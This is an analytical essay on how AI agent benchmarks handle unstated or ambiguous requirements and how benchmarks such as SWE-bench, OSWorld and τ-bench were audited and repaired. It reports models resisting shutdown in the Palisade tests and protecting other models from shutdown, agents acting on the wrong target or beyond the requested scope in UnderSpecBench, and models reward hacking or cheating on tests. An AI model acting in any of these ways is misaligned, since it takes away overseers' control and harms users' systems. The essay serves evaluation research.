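Wu and Gong tested agents on rules they could not infer. They wrote 60 cases in which the requested action breaks a company policy and 60 similar cases in which it doesn't. They removed all policy information from what the agent sees, so that a restricted document looks like any other. Five models broke the policy in 90% to 98% of the risky cases, which Wu and Gong attribute mainly to missing information. They also built a checker with access to the company's records, which classified 93.0% of the agents' runs correctly, compared with 68.8% for a filter that checked only the content. The practical remedy is to give the agent or a checker that information, because better judgement alone would not tell a model which actions are restricted.

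*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) is meant to test expectations that an agent can discover. Its 205 scenarios take place on a simulated iPhone. For example, when a user asks the agent to delete old documents to free up space, the agent should spare active projects and files without a backup.

Two experts independently reviewed each scenario. They checked that the agent could discover the requirement without "tricks", that other people would share the expectation, and that the pass conditions were objective. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also kept a scenario only if at least one leading model met every requirement and at least one scored 70% or less. The first condition shows that an agent can pass, though a single pass might be luck. The second makes the test harder than ordinary use, so the 48.3% pass rate of the best model, GPT-5.2-pro, doesn't mean that it would mishandle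 half of everyday requests.

Some of the reviewed expectations are still debatable. In one scenario, a user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so that each can listen to a podcast with one earbud. The agent must turn on mono audio, so that both earbuds carry the full sound, and move the left–right balance to the centre. Requiring mono audio seems fair, but the balance is an accessibility setting that a user with weaker hearing in one ear might have changed on purpose. The agent has no way to ask, and it fails if it leaves the balance alone.

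### Vague instructions for operations work

UnderSpecBench, the benchmark in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tests an expectation that most people would accept, which is that an agent shouldn't delete or change something when it doesn't know which thing the user means. Its tasks come from software operations, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. The researchers based each of the 69 task families on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. The starting environment and the correct action stay the same within a family, while the wording varies in three ways:

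- how clearly it states the action, on four levels
- how precisely it identifies the target, on four levels, from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects
- whether the action affects a contained system or a shared or production system, where a mistake would spread

These combinations give each task 32 versions, for 2,208 prompts in all. A program compares the environment before and after each run and checks the differences against a list of what the agent should change and a list of what must stay untouched. If a user wants one stale branch deleted and the agent deletes a colleague's branch, it has acted on the wrong target. If it deletes the right branch with a command that also removes others, it has gone out of scope. A run can count as both. It is a safe success only if the agent performed the intended action and made neither error.

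The researchers tested five combinations of model and agent program, all of which could act without a person's approval. Agents overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. They often took no action, so the shares of all runs were lower, at 27.0% to 46.3%. The paper's abstract incorrectly presents the higher figures as shares of all runs. Safe successes made up 15.5% to 36.8% of all runs.

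How precisely the instruction identified the target mattered most. Among runs in which the agent acted, safe success fell from 67.9% with a uniquely named target to 8.6% with the vaguest description, while actions on the wrong target rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Making the action less clear lowered safe success by less, from 50.9% to 29.4%. Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would affect a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when it would not (65.5%).

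The 75.1% shows how often agents changed the wrong thing when they could have stopped. A person about to delete one of several possible databases would normally check first. The figure doesn't measure how well agents choose, because an agent can't reliably pick the intended object when several fit the description. The benchmark doesn't count stopping or asking as overstepping, which makes it fairer on this point than AM-Bench's success rate.

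Scoring only completed work would favour agents that act without asking, even if they make more mistakes. DeepSeek-v4 in the OpenCode harness had the highest safe success rate, 36.8%, but also the highest rates of wrong-target and out-of-scope actions. It acted in 83.0% of runs and asked in only 1.7%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs in the same harness. The harness also affects how often a model asks. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex and 10.5% in OpenCode.

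The scope rule is less certain than the rule about targets. Even when the instruction named a unique target, 31.4% of the runs in which agents acted went out of scope, though some of those instructions were vague about the action. The paper concedes that the "minimal scope" may be debatable for a few tasks and that the grader may not credit a defensible alternative. Out-of-scope rates were highest, at 59.8% and 77.2%, for the two groups of tasks that involve running systems, where the agent often has to change a shared setting that affects more than the named target. Experienced operators could attempt a sample of these tasks to show whether staying within the stated scope is realistic.

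### Competing readings of the shutdown tests

Researchers can interpret the same failure very differently, as a dispute that began in 2025 shows. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that continuing would shut them down. It reported that several models, notably OpenAI's o3, sometimes resisted the shutdown, even when instructed to allow it. Some people took this as evidence of a self-preservation drive.

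In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reran a similar test with different instructions. They report that Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in fewer than a tenth of attempts when its instructions didn't mention shutdown, in more than four fifths when they told it to allow shutdown, and in every attempt when they made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths. With the clearest wording, o3 and another OpenAI model also complied every time. The original wording also produced full compliance when the shutdown request came after the maths was finished.

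Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models were mostly trying to finish the task and didn't know which instruction took priority. They counted any delay as non-compliance, so their low first compliance figure doesn't mean that Gemini resisted in all the other attempts. Their clearest wording changed two things at once, setting the priority and explaining how to comply. They added the explanation because Gemini had sometimes stopped, apparently believing that this was how to accept the shutdown.

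Palisade also tried stricter instructions, and resistance mostly fell but did not disappear. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Palisade considered both survival behaviour and ambiguous instructions as reasons but said these "can't be the whole explanation." Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Palisade's clearer wording in their environment and found it worked less well than their own wording.

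Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts that Palisade's results provide some evidence that current models resist shutdown in some situations. But he points out that Palisade used a single task, in which nothing harmful was at stake, and that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one of the 13 models.

The two sides also disagree about what a model should have understood without being told. A commenter on the DeepMind post compared the test to a maths quiz in which someone has told you to let them take your pen. You wouldn't hide the pen, the commenter argued, so the instruction to allow shutdown was clear enough. The researchers compared the test to an escape room, where a player told that taking a key will end the game may assume this is part of the puzzle. Gemini's written reasoning partly supports the escape room comparison, since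 it often includes speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

The rerun shows that wording strongly affected behaviour, but not that the models had no preference for staying on. Another commenter objected that a model might see that avoiding shutdown would help it finish its task but give more weight to an explicit order. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that a mild preference is possible and argue that this test is too sensitive to wording to measure it. That seems right. Resistance that persists after a clear order that the model understands would be much stronger evidence, so the few remaining cases in Palisade's tests matter more than the high rates under the original wording.

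Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found almost no scheming or sabotage for self-preservation once prompts no longer emphasized the importance of the goal. But another team reports that models protected other models from shutdown even without that emphasis.

### Scoring the two kinds of rule separately

Benchmark designers can find out whether an unstated rule is a shared expectation or an arbitrary requirement by giving people who do similar work the task exactly as the agent gets it. If nearly everyone avoids the prohibited action, agents should be able to avoid it too, but if many people take it, it is unfair to blame an agent for doing the same. This is a stricter check than asking reviewers whether a rule seems reasonable, because a rule can look obvious once someone has read it.

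The designer should then run the agent both with and without the rule stated. Three invented sets of results show how to interpret the comparison. Each figure is the share of attempts that break the rule.

| People, rule unstated | Agent, rule unstated | Agent, rule stated | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 1% | The agent obeys orders but misses what people take for granted |
| 90% | 95% | 1% | The rule is arbitrary, or the instruction encourages breaking it |
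| 5% | 95% | 60% | The agent often disregards the rule even when it knows it |

AM-Bench supplies the second and third figures. Agents broke constraints in 95.3% of runs when the instruction omitted them and in 1.3% when the instruction was complete. These figures fit both of the first two rows, so how to interpret the zero depends on what people would have done with the same requests and tools. AM-Bench did not measure this.

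Asking the model about an unstated requirement can provide further evidence of whether it understood it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that cheated on tests but, when asked, showed that they knew users didn't want this. A designer could show a fresh copy of the model the same instruction and ask which of several actions the user would object to. The list should include harmless actions, because a model that objects to everything hasn't shown that it understands the rule. If the model reliably picks out the prohibited action but takes it anyway during the test, the violation is hard to excuse as ignorance of the rule.

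A benchmark's main success rate should then count a run only if the agent finishes the task, obeys the stated rules and respects the shared expectations. Breaches of arbitrary rules should be reported as a separate figure. That figure would still help a company like the one with the onboarding folder estimate how much damage an agent could do without access to the company's policies.

Sometimes an attempt should not count as a success even though the agent broke no rule it could have known. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, some agents found information about later versions of the code in the project's history. NIST, the US standards institute, can count behavior as cheating even if it breaks no explicit rule, and does not try to decide whether the model should have understood what the task implied. An agent that looks up a fix has not shown that it can write one, so this approach is sensible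 for protecting a score, but it doesn't settle whether the agent ignored its user's wishes.

In AM-Bench's scheduling task, a designer who followed this approach would fail an agent for opening the packet if the tool's description warned of credentials and people given the same task did not open it. If the request encouraged opening it and the description gave no warning, the designer would record the exposure separately. An agent that copied the credentials into the customer's invitation would fail in either case, because it is obvious without a written rule that the customer shouldn't receive them.

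## Finding and repairing unintended ambiguity

Huang and colleagues deliberately removed details from AM-Bench's instructions, but other benchmarks have unintended gaps. The best-documented ones are in SWE-bench (2023), whose tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives an agent the project's code and an issue, which is a bug report or feature request posted on GitHub. The agent changes the code, and the grader then runs two groups of tests that the project's developers wrote and the agent does not see. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the agent has resolved the issue. The second checks that the rest of the software still works.

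OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an issue from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function accepts a setting called `copy` but ignores it, and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" An agent could reasonably make the function obey the setting. The project's developers decided to phase the setting out instead, and their test passes only if the function warns that `copy` is deprecated, in the exact words they chose in a discussion the agent can't read. An agent therefore fails if it makes the setting work or if it words the deprecation warning differently.

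The test was fine for its original purpose of checking the developers' own change. It became a hidden requirement when SWE-bench used it to grade other solutions to the same issue.

### The 2024 review

OpenAI and the SWE-bench team had 93 Python developers review 1,699 random tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings and discarded any task with a 2 or a 3. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and other problems. About 539 tasks remained, and 500 of them became SWE-bench Verified.

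Using the most severe rating also removes sound tasks. If each of the three reviewers independently had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a sound task, at least one would object to about 27% of sound tasks ($1 - 0.9^3$). OpenAI accepted losing some sound tasks to have more confidence in the ones it kept.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The removed tasks can't all have been impossible. If GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the 31.7% of tasks that passed the review, those successes account for about 10.5 of its original 16 points, and it must have solved about 8% of the removed tasks to earn the other 5.5. The remaining tasks were also easier on average, but that doesn't explain the whole increase, because OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty.

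### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9% and was rising slowly. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked the flaws they reported. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious flaws.

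In 49 of the tasks (35.5%), the tests were too narrow because they required one particular way of resolving the issue. One task was to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, use the code's type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests begin by importing a function called `get_annotation`, which the developers wrote as part of their solution. That name doesn't appear in the issue, and if an agent calls its function something else, the import fails and the test file can't run.

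In another 26 tasks (18.8%), the tests were too wide because they also checked for things the issue didn't ask for. For example, a single change to sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three problems in one function. The SWE-bench task describes only one of them, so an agent that correctly fixes only that problem fails the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other flaws.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model, o3, had trouble with, and unfair tests are one cause of such trouble. Suppose 90 of the 500 tasks are flawed, and o3 has trouble with 82 of those and 56 of the 410 sound ones. Then 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks would be flawed, compared with only 18% of the whole benchmark.

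If the reviewers were right, the true error rate is at least 82 in 500, or 16.4%. *SWE-bench Verified*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%, which was either too low or based on a more lenient definition of an error. The audit is also weak evidence about false passes. A task with weak tests is easy to pass, so o3 probably solved most such tasks consistently and the reviewers never saw them.

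### How prior exposure fills the gap

A model trained on a project's solution may pass a test that the task underspecifies. In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the tests require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning on this task includes an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", a detail that came from later versions of Django. An equally good programmer who hadn't seen those versions would probably have chosen another name and failed.

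OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that were judged almost impossible in the audit. Those tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of its score, about as much as the benchmark's best score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). A difference of a few points between two leading models could therefore reflect what they had seen in training. This doesn't prove that exposure to the tasks in training caused the rise, because earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks and GPT-5.2 may have guessed a few of the names.

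OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identifier. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

### What SWE-bench Pro added

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) adds information to its task descriptions to try to prevent hidden requirements. Each of its 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, comes with a rewritten issue and a list of requirements, which people wrote while referring to the tests. Where the tests call particular functions or classes, the description also names them, so the pylint task in this format would have mentioned `get_annotation`.

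One task is to add Google Books as a source of information for Open Library, an online book catalogue. The rewritten issue explains why the catalogue needs another source and what should happen when a book has no listed author. The requirements add details that no one could guess, such as the function name `stage_from_google_books` and the exact form of a web address.

Without the requirements and names, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%, both drops of about two thirds. The team attributes this to false failures, since agents with fewer instructions produce more varied solutions and the tests accept only a few. This probably explains much of the drop, but the requirements also make the work easier. In the Open Library task, they specify which files to change and how to handle awkward cases. People would have to review the failed attempts to separate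 the two effects.

The additions also narrow what the benchmark measures. The team acknowledges that the main scores reflect how well agents build something from a detailed description, not how well they resolve ambiguity.

### The 2026 audits of SWE-bench Pro

The best public score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. OpenAI ran an automatic filter over each task's instructions, tests and past attempts, which flagged 286 tasks. Coding agents then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 broken ones (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken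 and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

The earlier audit had also found two of the four main flaws: tests that required unstated implementation details, and tests for requirements that the prompt omitted. The other two were misleading prompts and tests that checked too little, so incomplete work passed. Detailed descriptions had therefore not removed the problem. Whoever writes the requirements has to notice every detail the tests depend on, because a single omission can make a good solution fail.

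Agents sometimes pass broken tasks. The best model scored 80.3%, which means it passed 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks are sound by the first count and 482 by the second, which is the engineers' count. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count, or 105 by the second. Tests that check too little explain some of these passes, but they were the main flaw in only about 30 tasks by the first count and 69 by the second. In at least 26 to 36 cases, the model passed despite overly strict tests, missing requirements or a misleading prompt. It may have guessed well, followed the project's conventions or remembered the solution.

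OpenAI's reviewers saw only the flagged tasks, so they could not find flaws that the filter had missed. They may also have been more likely to see flaws because they knew a filter had selected the tasks. OpenAI could have measured both problems by mixing in some unflagged tasks without telling the reviewers.

In May, Datacurve, the company behind the rival benchmark DeepSWE, published an audit that counted wrong verdicts on individual attempts at SWE-bench Pro. It reported that the benchmark's graders produced "8% false positives and 25% false negatives." VentureBeat reported that about a third of the verdicts were wrong, which is the sum of the two figures. Adding them is correct only if both are shares of all attempts. In the usual sense of the terms, 8% of the invalid attempts passed and 25% of the valid ones failed, so the overall error rate would be between 8% and 25%.

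Even if the right figure is a third, it doesn't confirm OpenAI's 30%, because a broken task can still grade many attempts correctly. Datacurve also benefits if developers lose trust in SWE-bench Pro, and its description of this competitor is questionable. Datacurve refers to "single-file changes averaging just 120 lines", whereas Deng and colleagues report reference solutions that average 107 lines across 4.1 files. Both audits still found that the graders often accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones.

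### Repairs to web and desktop benchmarks

WebArena's original graders, which often looked for particular words, could also reject valid solutions. *WebArena Verified* audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and corrected the graders. Agents now report their results in a fixed format that includes a code for the outcome. A program compares values by type, so a correct answer need not fail because of how the agent writes a date or a price. For tasks that change a website, the grader checks what the site has stored. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* says that the new version no longer uses a language model as a judge.

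WebArena Verified reports that the repair reduced false failures by about 11% on the one agent it tested. This could be a relative reduction, which would leave most of the false failures in place, or a drop of 11 percentage points, which would mean the old scores were far too low.

The project also offers a "Hard" subset that is cheaper to run. According to ServiceNow's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark*, this subset has 137 tasks in the paper but 258 in the released software, so anyone reporting a score on it should say which version they used.

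OSWorld tests agents on desktop tasks in Linux, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. Its creators, the XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before the first release in April 2024. Over the next 15 months, they received reports of about 300 problems, and about ten people then spent roughly two months on repairs. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) says the team mostly changed the graders and altered instructions only when necessary, so that new scores would stay comparable with old ones.

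One instruction is to join two data files that each start with a row of column names, but it doesn't specify what to do with the second file's row of names. The team left the instruction unchanged and had the grader accept every valid way of joining the files. Another task is to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, which have an empty line between them. The team decided that agents could double-space the empty line or leave it as it was.

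Epoch AI reviewed a later version of OSWorld and found serious errors in about 10% of the 361 tasks. In one task, the user asks for rental cars "from the 10th to the 11th", but the agent passes only if it sets both times to noon. In another, the user asks to zoom out "a little bit", and the agent passes with any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%.

Epoch's two reviewers disagreed about whether other tasks were ambiguous. One task says to align the first text box on a slide to the right, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. One reviewer thought it clearly meant the text, and the other found it ambiguous. They noticed that people who were more familiar with a kind of work, such as making slides, were less likely to find its instructions hopelessly ambiguous.

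Epoch infers from OSWorld's human baseline of 72% that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks. That limit holds only for tasks that people failed because of ambiguity. It is too low for ambiguity in general, because people can read an unclear instruction the intended way by luck or habit.

Epoch says that the 2025 repair updated most of the instructions, which is hard to reconcile with XLANG Lab's policy of changing them only when necessary. Epoch also found that the lab had changed about 10% of the instructions since then. An agent may therefore score higher on a later version partly because the instructions are clearer.

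### One correct outcome per conversation

τ-bench shows how gaps can survive even when designers work hard to remove them. Yao and colleagues aimed for one correct final database per task, but Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, found retail customers who want to pay with "the credit card" when they have several on file. The customer may pick a different card on each run, so loose wording may explain some of GPT-4o's drop over repeated runs after all.

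Cuadron and colleagues also found wrong answer keys. In one airline task, the expected outcome includes a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The airline's policy allows a certificate only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking, and the customer wants neither, so an agent can pass only by breaking the policy. Running the task many times may not expose such a mistake, because an agent that often breaks the policy will have a normal-looking success rate.

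The team corrected both sets of tasks and released them as τ-bench Verified. According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks, 24 of the 50 have known problems. Princeton HAL bases its main results on the other 26 instead of repairing these 24. Sierra, which maintains Yao and colleagues' benchmark, released its own corrected tasks in March 2026 as part of τ³-bench. Many of the corrections came from Amazon's audit and several from Anthropic.

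### An audit procedure

These audits suggest a procedure that a designer can follow before releasing a benchmark and repeat as models improve.

1. Give the instruction to several people who do this kind of work and have not seen the grader. Ask them to complete the task and note every choice that the instruction left to them.
2. Run the grader on all their solutions, on an empty attempt and on a deliberately wrong one.
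3. Run strong models from several developers many times. Review every task that they all fail, along with a random sample of the other tasks and of the attempts that passed.
4. List everything the grader checks. Mark each item as stated in the instruction, possible to work out from the environment, or neither.
5. For each item marked "neither", add it to the instruction or stop requiring it. Then repeat the first two steps with new people.

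A task might ask for the cheapest MacBook when its grader accepts only a new one. If one person in five would choose a cheaper refurbished machine, two solvers will disagree only 32% of the time, while five solvers will include at least one disagreement 67% of the time. Two experts, the number in Anthropic's guide, are therefore a minimum. Asking solvers to note their choices also helps, since one who buys the new machine may mention having seen a cheaper refurbished one.

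The reference solution should come from an independent solver. Every SWE-bench task has a reference solution that passes, because the same developers wrote the solution and the tests. That solution shows that the tests can be passed, but it can't reveal requirements the developers never wrote down. For example, an independent solver would have had no reason to name a function `get_annotation`.

The third step has become more useful as models have improved. When GPT-4o could solve only 16% of SWE-bench, its failure on a task was weak evidence that the task was flawed. A task that several much stronger models fail dozens of times deserves a closer look, though it may still be sound, as 56 of the 138 tasks in OpenAI's audit were.

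Using models from several developers matters because a designer who reviews only one model's failures will mostly fix the tasks that were unfair to that model. The sample of passed attempts is meant to catch false passes, which a review of failures would miss.

In the fourth step, the designer has to judge what an agent could reasonably work out. OpenAI's investigator agents read the surrounding code to judge this, because a project's existing functions often show how a new one should behave. In the MacBook task, an agent could infer that the machine must be new from a user profile containing "new devices only", provided it can read the profile. Without such a profile, the requirement belongs under "neither".

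### Rewriting the instruction or widening the grader

The designer can repair the MacBook task by asking for the cheapest new MacBook or by accepting the cheapest machine of either kind. The choice depends on what the task is supposed to measure. If a typical user would be happy with either machine, the grader should accept both. If the task is meant to test whether the agent compares prices among new computers, the instruction should include the word "new".

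Some graders are hard to extend to every valid solution. In the scikit-learn task, one reasonable solution makes the `copy` setting work and another phases it out, so accepting both would require two sets of tests. It would be simpler to tell the agent that the maintainers want to phase out the setting, and have the tests accept any clear warning. The pylint tests are easier to fix because the issue shows the output the user wants. The tests could check the finished diagram and ignore the names of the functions that produced it.

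Rewriting an instruction can also make a task harder. In the sympy task, the designer could add the two missing problems to the description, giving the agent three problems to solve, or delete the tests for those two and leave one problem. Both versions would be fair, but the first would require more work.

The kind of repair also determines what happens to old scores.

| Repair | Effect on difficulty | Old scores |
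|---|---|---|
| Add the missing detail to the instruction | Usually easier, because the agent no longer has to guess | The old agents must run again |
| Accept more valid results | The work is the same, but more attempts pass | The designer can regrade saved attempts |
| Add tests for incomplete work | The work is the same, but fewer attempts pass | The designer can regrade saved attempts |
| Correct the answer key | The work is the same, but different attempts pass | The designer can regrade saved attempts |
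| Remove the task | Depends on which tasks remain | The designer can recalculate them from each task's results |

Regrading works because the agent never saw the grader, so a different grader would not have changed what it did. XLANG Lab's preference for changing graders makes sense for the same reason, although its scores stay comparable only if someone regrades the old attempts. Regrading requires a complete record of each attempt. ServiceNow's version of WebArena can grade from saved network traffic, without running the websites again.

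Hugging Face's *GAIA-Verified* repaired the GAIA benchmark without changing any question's wording or the original scoring program. It found that 27 of the 165 public questions were defective, often because a web page had changed since the question was written. It removed 18 and corrected the stored answers to the other nine. Anyone who saved an agent's old answers can rescore them on the remaining 147 questions. Because a precise question can become unfair later, a single audit before release isn't enough.

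Removing tasks makes scores less precise. With 26 airline tasks instead of 50, each task counts for 3.8 percentage points instead of 2, so a small lead is weaker evidence that one agent is better than another. If agents mostly failed the removed tasks, the average score will also rise even though the agents haven't improved. An agent that passed 60 of 100 tasks, including 2 of 20 broken ones, would score 72.5% after the designer removed the broken tasks.

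Repairs can also show that a benchmark is easier than it looked, which leaves less room for agents to improve. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks, including one that asked for a database query in PostgreSQL while the tests expected output from Spark SQL, a different system. Several tasks that no agent had solved became solvable, and no task in the new version remained unsolved.

When a repair changes the instructions, the designer should rerun at least one older agent on the new version. Suppose that agent scored 50% before the repair and 58% after it, while a newer agent scores 65% on the repaired tasks. Comparing the newer agent's score with the older agent's published score would suggest an improvement of 15 points, but the difference on the repaired tasks is only 7 points.
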